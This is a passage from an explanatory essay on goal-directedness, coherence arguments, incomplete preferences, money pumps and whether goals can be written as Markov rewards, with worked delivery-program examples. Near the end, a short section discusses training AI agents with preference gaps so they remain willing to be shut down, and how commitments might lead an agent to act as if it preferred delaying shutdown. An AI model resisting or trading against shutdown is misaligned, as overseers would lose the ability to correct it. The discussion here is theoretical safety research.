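| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict it, so it doesn't count as a cheese-seeker. A mouse that avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give it a negative score instead.

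Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β then halves. A system that can't affect the outcome always scores 0. For a series of decisions, the maximum score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of actions available at each decision, so a system that makes ten dispatches with three possible routes each can score at most 10 × ln 3, or about 11.

If we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score over a set of utility functions. The choice of set matters because if utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Dewey's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over variables such as the cheese or the position of the mouse, which don't include the actions themselves.

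They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent had to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff. Wind blew it off course 30% of the time. As they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards 0, both for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell, because it was easier to succeed by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one it had been given.

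A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, since we may have measured the wrong variable. Two policies that differ only in their first move can also get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the grid. And calculating the score may be impractical for large systems.

### Looking for beliefs inside

The table and search versions of the delivery program get the same score, because their outputs are identical. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add conditions on a system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world and has to infer it from signals. A machine passes their test if we can assign a belief to each of its internal states in such a way that

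- each new input takes it to a state whose belief follows from the old one by Bayes' rule;
- its output is always the best action for its current belief.

They show that a machine built from a problem by the engineer Edward Sondik passes. The world is in state 1 or state 2, and the machine stores one number m, which we interpret as the probability it assigns to the world being in state 1. It takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise.

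Suppose m = 0, so the machine is certain of state 2 and takes action 1. In Sondik's problem, the world then moves to state 1 or stays in state 2 with equal probability. Signal 1 has a 20% chance of appearing in state 1 and a 60% chance in state 2. If signal 1 appears, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The machine's own formula for updating m gives 15/20 − 1/2, which is also 0.25. If it gave 0.3, the machine would fail for this problem. The definition requires exact agreement and does not cover approximate reasoning.

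The beliefs don't have to be true, just as the environment in McGregor and colleagues' framework doesn't have to be the real one.

Some machines fail the definition whatever problem we choose. Suppose a program decides between A and B by tossing a coin after each traffic report. The report is the same whichever way the coin lands, so Bayes' rule gives the same belief. The program therefore sometimes takes A and sometimes B with the same belief, but the definition allows only one action for each belief.

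Every deterministic machine passes the test, though, if we can invent the problem after seeing the machine. We can make the hidden state of the world an exact copy of the machine's internal state, have the two change in step, and reward only the action the machine takes. The machine's "belief" is then always certain and correct. So the test can rule out a deterministic machine only if we choose the problem first.

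Even then, it doesn't distinguish the search version from the table version. The table version tracks all the reports so far to find the right row. We can assign each row the belief justified by the reports that lead to it, and the table version's route is the best one for that belief whenever the search version's route is.

### Pushing the system off course

We can test whether a system is an optimiser by disturbing it and seeing whether it recovers, instead of looking for beliefs. Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even when disturbed. The definition applies to the whole system, including the thing that is changing, so it doesn't require a separate agent.

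Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from it, which moves x downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If you overwrite the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Some other values fall outside the basin of attraction, the set of guesses from which the program reaches 1.414. If you overwrite the guess with −1, the program settles on −1.414, and if you overwrite it with 0, it stays at 0 because the slope there is zero.

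| System | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley. |
| Growing tree | Yes | It grows to full size even if you cut off branches. |
| Builders with a plan and materials | Yes | They replace a wall that someone removes overnight. |
| Moving billiard balls | No | If you move one ball, they all may stop in different places. |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push, it stays in its new orbit. |
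| Bottle cap | No | It keeps water in, but doesn't bring spilled water back. |

The tree meets this definition although it doesn't search for anything, so the definition is broader than Hubinger and colleagues'. But this broader definition can distinguish between two programs that behave identically when nothing goes wrong. Suppose one navigation program reads out a fixed list of turns, and another works out the next turn from the van's current position. If we move the van three streets away, only the second program gets it to the customer.

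*The ground of optimization* also discusses how easily we can change a system's target. Changing a few memory cells may be enough to make a vase-moving robot take the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change would make a ball roll to a different valley.

The hardest part of the definition to make precise is "small". If we measure the target set by its probability, it stops being small once the optimiser is there. A van with a good navigation program has perhaps a 99% chance of reaching the right address. To use the probability without the program, we have to decide what the van would do instead, and the answer would be very different if it stood still than if it turned at random at each junction. We could count configurations, but a continuous system has infinitely many of them, and the relative size of two sets of configurations depends on the coordinates we use. It is also unclear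 how much smaller than the basin the target has to be.

In a comment on the essay, Wentworth described a program that solves an optimisation problem in one step, by differentiating the function and finding where the slope is zero, rather than moving gradually towards the answer. Another reader replied that the program still counts as an optimising system, because its output register can start with any contents and ends up with the correct answer. Wentworth pointed out that the same is true of any deterministic program that produces an output, so every such program would be an optimising system.

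### Testing people and language models

The most practical way to test this claim for people is usually to fix the list of options and check their choices for contradictions. GARP does this for shopping by looking for contradictory chains of purchases. A single contradiction is enough to fail the test, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. One common score is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when a purchase counts as evidence against an alternative only if the alternative cost less than e times what the buyer spent. Program Q spent €9 each day when the other day's bundle would have cost €6, so it scores 6/9, or about 0.67. Program P never contradicts itself and scores 1.

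A high score is good evidence of optimisation only if a buyer choosing at random would probably have scored lower. Suppose that on each of program Q's two days, a buyer picks at random among the bundles that cost exactly €9. Its choices violate GARP only if it hires at most 3 van-hours on the first day and at most 3 bike-hours on the second. Each has a probability of 1/3, so the buyer passes eight times out of nine. Passing with only two purchases is therefore almost no evidence that a buyer is maximising anything. A useful experiment needs many budgets that cross each other.

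*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies a similar test to large language models. It uses their choices across a range of scenarios to check whether their stated preferences fit a consistent utility function, and whether that function has the expected utility property. It reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and concludes that value systems emerge in these models without developers programming them in.

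This finding could have been different, because if a model chose at random from each pair of options, about one in four sets of three options would form a cycle. But some forms of consistency have nothing to do with values. A model that always picks the first option it reads will seem to have a perfect ranking if the questions always present the options in the same order. Researchers can check for this by asking each question with the options in both orders.

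A weaker model's preferences may also look less coherent because it misreads more questions. This would add random errors to its answers even if its preferences were the same as a stronger model's. Researchers could test this by asking questions in the same format that have nothing to do with values, such as which of two cities is larger, and checking whether consistency improves just as much with capability.

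Stated preferences also don't show what a model will do. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative, because text is its action. A better test would be to infer utilities from one set of answers, then use them to predict results outside the text, such as which of two broken programs the model repairs when it has time for only one.

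## Must an agent that cannot be exploited have a complete ranking?

A contradiction in a program's choices matters more if it leaves the program worse off. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with. Coherence arguments are attempts to show, from money pumps and similar losses, that a capable agent must maximise expected utility. If they succeed, such an agent must have a complete ranking, because maximising expected utility requires one.

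### Pumping a cycle

Suppose the delivery firm needs a permit for one of three roads, A, B and C. Its program prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay €1 to swap a permit for one it prefers. It holds the permit for A and has €10. The program swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, paying a trader €1 each time. It now has its original permit and €7, and the trader can repeat the trades.

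A program that knows the offers in advance can avoid this pump. Suppose it also knows that the trader will leave after the first refusal. If it reached the third offer, it would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and €7, while refusing would leave it with C and €9. It prefers C to A, so it accepts only the first offer and ends with C and €9, which it prefers to the A and €10 it started with.

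The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. Here is a version for a program with €10 and no permit:

| Stage | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | Buy A for €1, or wait |
| 2 | Take B for free, or wait |
| 3 | Take A for free, or take C for free |

At stage 3 the program would take C, because it prefers C to A. At stage 2 it would therefore take B, because it prefers B to C. At stage 1 the choice is between A for €1 and B for free, and it buys A if it would pay slightly more than €1 to have A instead of B. It then ends with A and €9. It could have had A and €10 by waiting twice, but only by taking A at stage 3, when it prefers C.

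This is a good argument against cycles of strict preference, but having no cycles is a weaker condition than having a complete ranking. A program could prefer A to B and B to C while having a preference gap between A and C. Its preferences would then contain no cycle, but they would be neither transitive nor complete.

### Pumping a gap

The program that puts no price on a minute does not rank route A (30 minutes, €4) against route B (20 minutes, €9). It also does not rank B against A+, which is the same as A but costs ten cents less.

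Suppose the program starts with a permit for A+. A trader offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A. The program has no preference against either swap. If it accepts both, it has exchanged A+ for A and is ten cents worse off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long defended coherence arguments, argues that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump.

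However, the program's preferences don't require it to accept either trade. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap, it accepts both trades a quarter of the time. It loses money only if it happens to accept both, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences loses money by following its strict preferences.

### What the theorems say about exploitation

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, 2023) reconstructs the usual coherence argument in two premises. The first is that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't pursue dominated strategies. It would follow that we can represent such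 agents as expected utility maximisers.

Thornley denies the first premise, and goes through the theorems that people have cited for it:

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected utility representation | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose beliefs break the laws of probability, or who update by a rule other than conditionalisation, can be led into a sure loss | Any condition on preferences between outcomes |
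| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Both preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some distribution that gives every possible situation a positive probability | Any argument for completeness or transitivity, which it assumes |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If a program gives fog and clear weather a probability of 0.6 each, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns €1 in fog and 60 cents for another that returns €1 in clear weather. It spends €1.20 and gets back €1 whatever happens. The loss shows that something is wrong with its probabilities, but we can fix them without deciding how many euros a minute is worth.

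The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, but to apply it, we must already know how good each action would be in each situation, on a single scale. The program with no price on a minute has no such scale. Shah accepts that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, but considers leaving this out a benign mistake. Thornley disagrees, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

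Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness, and so treats a relation without cycles as transitive, and a transitive relation as ranking every pair.

Money-pump arguments might still support the first premise, but their conclusions aren't theorems in the same sense, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley proposes a policy that breaks one of these assumptions, under which the agent never chooses anything strictly worse than an option it has turned down. When the program swaps A+ for B, it turns down A+, so it must then refuse to swap B for A, which is worse than A+. It has no reason to regret the refusal, since it doesn't prefer A to B.

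The policy never forces a program that foresees its later choices to act against a strict preference. Suppose the program turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, but the program prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Since both remaining options are worse than X, a program that foresaw this choice would have taken X. The same reasoning works for longer series of trades.

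The argument assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. The program may have to take A if B closes unexpectedly after it gives up A+. Thornley would attribute this loss to ignorance, since an agent with a complete ranking can also be surprised. We also have to apply the policy to the final results of a connected series of choices. Otherwise, if tolls double on Tuesday, a program that refuses everything worse than the routes it turned down on Monday might never send another van.

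Later in 2023, Sami Petersen gave a fuller treatment using a rule called dynamic strong maximality, which applies to whole plans. Roughly, the agent chooses a plan only if it prefers no other available plan, and then carries it out. Without uncertainty, it never has to act against its preferences along the way. If it preferred a different ending partway through, it would have preferred the plan with that ending from the start and would not have chosen the original one.

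Petersen also considers whether avoiding money pumps would gradually "trammel" the agent, making it behave as if the gaps in its ranking had closed. This doesn't have to happen when the set of trades is known and there is no uncertainty. The program can plan to end with either A+ or B, but not A. Choosing B over A+ doesn't commit it to ranking B higher, and it could swap back to A+ later. It could also take a route that costs €6 and lasts 25 minutes, because that route isn't worse than either of them.

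### Should past offers matter?

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness with a money pump structured like the trades from A+ to B to A. The agent's preferences don't force it to take the losing path. But Gustafsson argues that if an agent may rationally have a gap, each step along that path is permissible, so the agent could make no irrational choice and still end up with something worse than it could have had.

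Gustafsson needs a premise called decision-tree separability to conclude that each step is permissible. Under this premise, whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Consider the case where two programs both hold B and are offered A, but one gave up A+ to get B and the other started with B. They have the same preferences and face the same possible futures, so separability implies that either both may take A or neither may. But Thornley's policy allows only the second to take A.

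Separability has some appeal because A+ is no longer available to either program, and refusing A won't bring it back. We usually criticise people who let sunk costs affect their decisions. A program that follows the policy also needs a reliable record of what it turned down. If an engineer restarts it without its memory, it may complete the pump.

But the record differs from an ordinary sunk cost. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive makes the rest of the evening worse. The program that refuses A because it turned down A+ gives up nothing it prefers to B, and it ensures that its choices don't add up to a loss. It had to choose between A and B without preferring either, and its history is at least as good a guide as a coin toss.

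Gustafsson's conclusion is also about what rationality requires, while coherence arguments in AI safety predict what advanced systems will do. Even if rationality requires separability, an engineer can build a system that violates it, and that system may lose nothing by doing so. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

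### What an agent with gaps maximises

An agent with gaps has no utility function in the usual sense, but a numerical score may still match its strict preferences. A *Richter–Peleg utility* gives equally good options the same number, and gives x a higher number than y whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y. It places no condition on options with a gap between them.

For the program with no price on a minute, any positive price produces such a score if lower total costs count as higher scores. Prices of €1 and €0.50 a minute both put A and B above C. But €1 puts B above A and €0.50 ties them, while the program does neither. So we can't tell from one of these scores which pairs the program leaves unranked.

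Gorno and Monteiro (2026), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, prove that preferences have such a utility exactly when they meet two conditions. The first is strong acyclicity, meaning that if a chain of "at least as good as" comparisons returns to its starting point, every comparison in it is a tie. The second is a version of separability, in Debreu's sense rather than Gustafsson's, applied after adding all the comparisons that follow by transitivity.

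With countably many options, strong acyclicity is enough. For transitive preferences, we can reuse the sum that gave complete rankings a utility function, where u(x) is the total weight of the options strictly worse than x and the listed options have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If we list the routes in the order A, B, C, A+, then u(C) = 0, u(A) = u(B) = 1/8 and u(A+) = 5/8, although the program ranks neither A+ nor B above the other.

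Strong acyclicity still rules out some sensible-looking preferences. Suppose a program treats travel times as equally good if they are less than two minutes apart, and otherwise prefers the faster one. It is indifferent between 20 minutes and 21.5, and between 21.5 and 23, but prefers 20 to 23. The two ties require all three times to have the same number, but the preference requires 20 to have a higher number than 23, so no Richter–Peleg utility exists. If the program has gaps instead of ties between close times, the negative of the travel time is a Richter–Peleg utility.

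When there are uncountably many options, Debreu's condition for complete rankings requires a countable set of options that separates every strictly ranked pair. Gorno and Monteiro replace each option in this set with a group that contains no strictly ranked pair, and the groups may include added artificial options. For complete rankings, their condition reduces to Debreu's, so the lexicographic ranking of pairs of real numbers fails it.

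A social ranking of infinitely many generations can also fail the separability condition. Suppose one future is better than another if some generations are better off and none are worse off, and swapping the welfare of finitely many generations makes no difference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score meets both requirements. Gorno and Monteiro show that this is because such a ranking fails their condition.

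Any option that maximises a Richter–Peleg utility is maximal, because a preferred option would have a higher score. Gorno and Monteiro also prove two results in the other direction for transitive preferences that have such a utility:

- For any set of options, some Richter–Peleg utility has exactly the maximal options as its maximisers.
- For any option x, some Richter–Peleg utility puts x at the top of every set in which x is maximal.

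The utility in the first result has to depend on the set, because no single score reproduces the program's choices from every set. A and B would need the same score, since both are maximal when they are the only options, and so would A+ and B for the same reason. A and A+ would then have the same score, but A+ must score higher than A. This is the same failure of property β we found earlier, when the program dropped A after A+ became available.

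The score may also be more complicated than a price on time. Suppose route D takes 26 minutes and has a toll of €7.50. It is maximal because A is slower and B is more expensive. But D has a lower total cost than A only if a minute is worth more than 87.5 cents, and a lower total cost than B only if a minute is worth less than 25 cents, so no price on time makes D the best of the three. One score that ranks D first is the larger of minutes ÷ 26 and toll ÷ 7.5, plus a small multiple of (minutes + toll), where lower scores are better.

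We can also represent the gaps with a set of utilities, ranking one option at least as high as another exactly when every utility does. Here each positive price per minute gives one utility, so route x is at least as good as route y if it costs no more at every such price. A is cheaper than B below €0.50 a minute and B is cheaper above it, so there is a gap between them. If the firm decides that a minute is worth between €0.80 and €1.20, B is cheaper at every remaining price and the gap disappears.

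Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of this for lotteries in 2004. If preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition, some set of utility functions represents them, even if they are incomplete. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every function in the set.

Suppose a program has two utility functions for parcels and prefers one option to another only when both functions rank it higher. Both give 1 to early delivery and 0 to loss, but one gives late delivery 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. The program prefers a 95% chance of early delivery, with a 5% chance of loss, to certain late delivery, because 0.95 is higher than both 0.9 and 0.5. It prefers certain late delivery to a 40% chance of early delivery, because 0.4 is lower than both. If the chance is 80%, the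 two functions disagree, so the program prefers neither option and its ranking has a gap.

If the agent can choose any mixture of a finite set of lotteries, and its preferences satisfy these conditions, each maximal mixture also maximises the expected value of a single utility function that respects the agent's strict preferences. Allowing mixtures matters because it can stop an option such as route D from being maximal. Taking A with 60% probability and B with 40% gives an average of 26 minutes and €6. If the program judges lotteries by their average time and toll, this mixture is better than D, so D is no longer maximal.

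### A committee that misses good trades

John Wentworth has suggested thinking of an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee makes a trade only if no member objects. In the delivery program, one subagent's utility could depend only on minutes and the other's only on tolls.

If the committee holds A+, the toll subagent vetoes a swap for B. If it holds B, the minutes subagent vetoes a swap for A. These vetoes prevent the money pump without requiring the program to remember earlier offers. But what the committee ends up with depends on what it started with, and it needs another rule to choose between A and B when it holds neither. Markets have a similar structure, since each trader can refuse a trade that makes their own portfolio worse. Wentworth uses them as an example of a system that is hard to exploit but in general has no single utility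 function.

Wentworth later changed position. In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such a committee can do better by committing itself in advance to trades that one member would otherwise veto. Here is their argument applied to the routes. On half of all mornings, the program holds A and can swap it for B. On the other half, it holds B and can swap it for A+. It can choose from four plans before it knows which kind of morning it will be:

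| Plan | Result, with equal chances | Ranking that would give the same choices |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A or B | None that puts A+ above A |
| Accept both swaps | B or A+ | A+, B, A |
| Accept B, refuse A+ | B or B | B, A+, A |
| Refuse B, accept A+ | A or A+ | A+, A, B |

A committee that vetoes every trade across a gap refuses both swaps. Accepting both is better, since it keeps the same chance of B and replaces a half chance of A with a half chance of A+. If the two subagents can make a binding agreement, each should want to commit to accepting both swaps.

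The argument also works when the two offers aren't equally common. Suppose the program starts with A on three mornings out of four and with B on the rest. It can accept B on a third of the mornings it starts with A, and accept A+ every morning it starts with B. It then ends with B a quarter of the time, as it would if it refused every offer, but it has swapped a one-in-four chance of A for a one-in-four chance of A+.

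This is the strongest case for completeness, because it doesn't depend on the agent forgetting its past or tossing coins. In these examples, refusing every trade across a gap wastes an opportunity that the agent can see from the start. When the offers are equally common, each of the three plans that avoid the waste gives the same choices as a complete ranking, so we might conclude from the agent's choices that it had filled its gap.

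Thornley replies to objections involving chance by pointing out that bad luck can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off than if it had chosen differently. That doesn't fully answer this case, because refusing both swaps is worse even before the outcome of any chance event is known. But an agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen's does, can reject that plan and still have no preference among the other three. It has to coordinate its choices, but it doesn't have to give B a fixed place in a ranking.

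In practice, the size of the gap depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If it plans one day at a time, it might put a high price on a minute on Monday and a low one on Tuesday. If both days' savings count towards the same totals, this can waste time or money, as it did for the program that chose different roads in two districts. An agent that planned both days together would avoid the waste, but its choices would have to be consistent across both days. The more decisions a single plan covers, the harder it is to distinguish the agent from one with a complete ranking.

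### Does selection push agents towards coherence?

An agent can have an incentive to become coherent even if no theorem guarantees that it will. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argued that we can't infer that a system has goals from its intelligence alone, because a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out.

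Grace describes three ways this could happen. An agent might notice that its preferences conflict and change them. The people or selection processes that produce agents might favour coherent ones. And coherent agents might do better than incoherent ones in competition.

For example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly these purchases. But if the program actually cares about gym access and money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program, its designers and its users then all have a reason to change how it chooses.

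This argument relies on preferences that exist inside the system, separately from its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happy to sit and talk. In the second, one person wants to go to the mountains, the other wants to go to the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to move once the couple settle their disagreement. Ngo objected that we don't know enough about minds to define preferences without referring to behaviour, so Grace's account may still face Shah's original problem. The objection is weaker for a program whose designers can inspect how it stores and compares options.

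Grace expects reformed agents to stay close to their original preferences. If an agent's price for a red ball varies between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing a particular sequence of trades. An agent that settles on a price also stops working against itself, so it should pursue its goals more effectively. But Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to reform is. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and the argument may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

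Selection pressure comes from losses, so it should be stronger against cyclic preferences than against gaps, where a program has no ranking between two options. A program with cyclic preferences can lose money by doing exactly what it prefers. A program with gaps can avoid the loss by remembering what it turned down or by planning ahead, and selection may then have no loss to act on.

Several years after Shah's post, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it had missed the point of the original argument. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, a trader can take three cents from it in one round. Yudkowsky argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, would penalise such circular strategies, as evolution does in organisms. An agent could in theory prefer histories that contain circular trades, but training in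 almost any environment that grades later outcomes would remove such a preference.

Another commenter answered that this argument has two parts. We first need a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes, and only then can we infer how a competent agent will pursue them. Shah, the commenter said, had only objected to leaving out the first part. Training on outcomes can give us that reason, but this is a fact about how developers train AI systems and doesn't follow from the coherence theorems.

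The same commenter imagined a school class with a pretend stock market, in which the students don't care about finishing with more money and only want share prices to show their favourite numbers. They would pass up obvious profits. Someone else replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded coherently. That prediction is reasonable if the market's rules prevent students without money from influencing prices, and if some students want to make money.

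Whether selection fills a gap in the ranking also depends on what it rewards. If engineers train the delivery program to minimise minutes plus tolls in euros, they price each minute at €1, and a program that keeps choosing A over B will score worse. If they only require each trip to take less than 40 minutes and cost less than €12, A and B both pass every time, and training does not favour a program that ranks them.

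Developers could also select for gaps deliberately. Thornley has proposed training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they stay willing to be shut down. An agent with a suitable gap between early and late shutdown would not prefer the later one, and so would have less reason to give something up for a delay. If gaps always led to exploitation, competent agents would tend to lose them and the proposal would be unlikely to work. Thornley's policy removes that objection for trades the agent can foresee, but the commitments that Wentworth and Lorell describe could still undermine the proposal if they led the agent to act as if it preferred one shutdown time to another.

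## Can every goal pursued over time be written as a reward?

Even if the firm fills every gap in its program's preferences, it still has to give the program a goal for a whole day of dispatches. Engineers usually do this by giving the program a reward after each step. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that maximising the expected total reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which goals it holds for.

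### Rewards that need the whole history

If the program's ranking of lotteries over histories satisfies the four axioms of expected utility, every history has a utility. We can then reward each step by the amount it adds:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole day. For example, if the morning trip raises the utility from 0 to 10 and the evening trip raises it to 12, the rewards are 10 and 2.

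So the four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened. But whoever calculates the reward then has to remember the whole history. With four possible traffic reports and three routes, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible histories of ten dispatches. Most learning algorithms use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, and the four axioms don't guarantee that one exists.

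### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Each possible step t must have a discount γ, between 0 and 1, such that for any two lotteries A and B over histories,

1/(1+γ) × (t, then A) + γ/(1+γ) × B ∼ 1/(1+γ) × (t, then B) + γ/(1+γ) × A.

Putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ. The axiom expresses this as indifference between two lotteries, so we can test it using preferences alone.

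With a discount of 1, both weights are a half. If a coin toss decides whether the program has a good or a bad afternoon, and we have to put an extra trip before one of them, the program must not care which. With a discount of 1/2, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and an extra trip before both afternoons halves the difference between them. With a discount of 0, nothing after the step matters, as when the depot closes for good.

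To get a reward from the axiom, let A be any history h and B the empty history, which has utility 0. Taking utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ gives

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the utility of step t alone. The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has an expected utility function of this form. The rewards are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number. The current version of the paper links to a proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

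Here is a small case. Suppose the program's preferences give one prompt delivery a utility of 10, one late delivery 4, and two prompt deliveries 15. Since 15 = 10 + γ × 10, the discount after a prompt delivery is 0.5. Suppose it is also 0.5 after a late one. The utilities of longer histories follow:

| History | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, late | 10 + 0.5 × 4 | 12 |
| Late, prompt | 4 + 0.5 × 10 | 9 |
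| Prompt, prompt, late | 10 + 0.5 × 12 | 16 |

The program's preferences could contradict any of these numbers. For example, if it preferred "late, prompt" to "prompt, late", these rewards and discounts would be wrong.

Bowling and colleagues also show that the fifth axiom is equivalent to saying that the past never changes which future is better, if we allow discounts above 1 and set aside steps after which nothing matters. A program that prefers future A to future B must still prefer A to B after any step.

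### Goals that depend on an earlier step

Suppose two roads, A and B, each pass through a village, and the firm wants to avoid disturbing the same village twice in a day. The program sends one van in the morning and one in the evening. Let a Markov reward pay m for the morning trip and e for the evening trip, depending on the road:

| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
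| A | B | Yes | m(A) + e(B) |
| B | A | Yes | m(B) + e(A) |
| A | A | No | m(A) + e(A) |
| B | B | No | m(B) + e(B) |

The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be higher than both unacceptable totals. No Markov reward can therefore express this goal. The goal violates the fifth axiom because the better evening road depends on the morning road.

The example follows a case from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each, they prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks. They also give efficient algorithms that, given a task and an environment, either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

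The answer can depend on whether all acceptable policies must have the same total reward. Suppose the firm accepts everything except sending both vans by B. If the three acceptable policies have the same total, then m(A) = m(B) and e(A) = e(B), so the unacceptable policy has that total too. But if the acceptable policies only have to score higher than the unacceptable one, we can give a reward of 1 for each trip by A and 0 for each trip by B.

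Another of their cases is a task about a situation that never arises. A firm might insist that its program would take road A if it were at the south depot, although the program never leaves the north depot. Changing only what the program would do in the south changes no history, so no reward can favour one version of the program over the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that we compare policies through the histories they produce. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe this way of deriving preferences over policies from preferences over histories as natural, but just one choice.

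We can solve the problem of the two villages by adding memory: if the state includes the morning road, the evening reward can be 1 for the other road and 0 for the same one. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, finds the smallest memory needed when the number of steps is fixed. The method groups two histories together if they end in the same physical state and the chooser is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows, provided both conditions still hold after any further step is added to both histories. The program then only has to remember the group, which for the villages means remembering which of the two roads was taken. The result requires complete and continuous preferences, among other conditions, and the chooser must not change its mind about a plan partway through.

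Alternatively, we can use several rewards at once. One reward could count trips by A and another could count trips by B, and the acceptable policies would be those that earn at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies in this setting can be picked out by some list of Markov rewards.

### Combining goals with different discounts

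Two goals can each have a Markov reward even though their sum has none. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives a reward of 0.3, with a daily discount factor of 0.9.

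| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the person makes the same calculation each day, they'll play every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

This also violates the fifth axiom. Playing one day and then working is better than always working. If we put a day of play before both plans, the order reverses, because 3.18 is less than 3.20.

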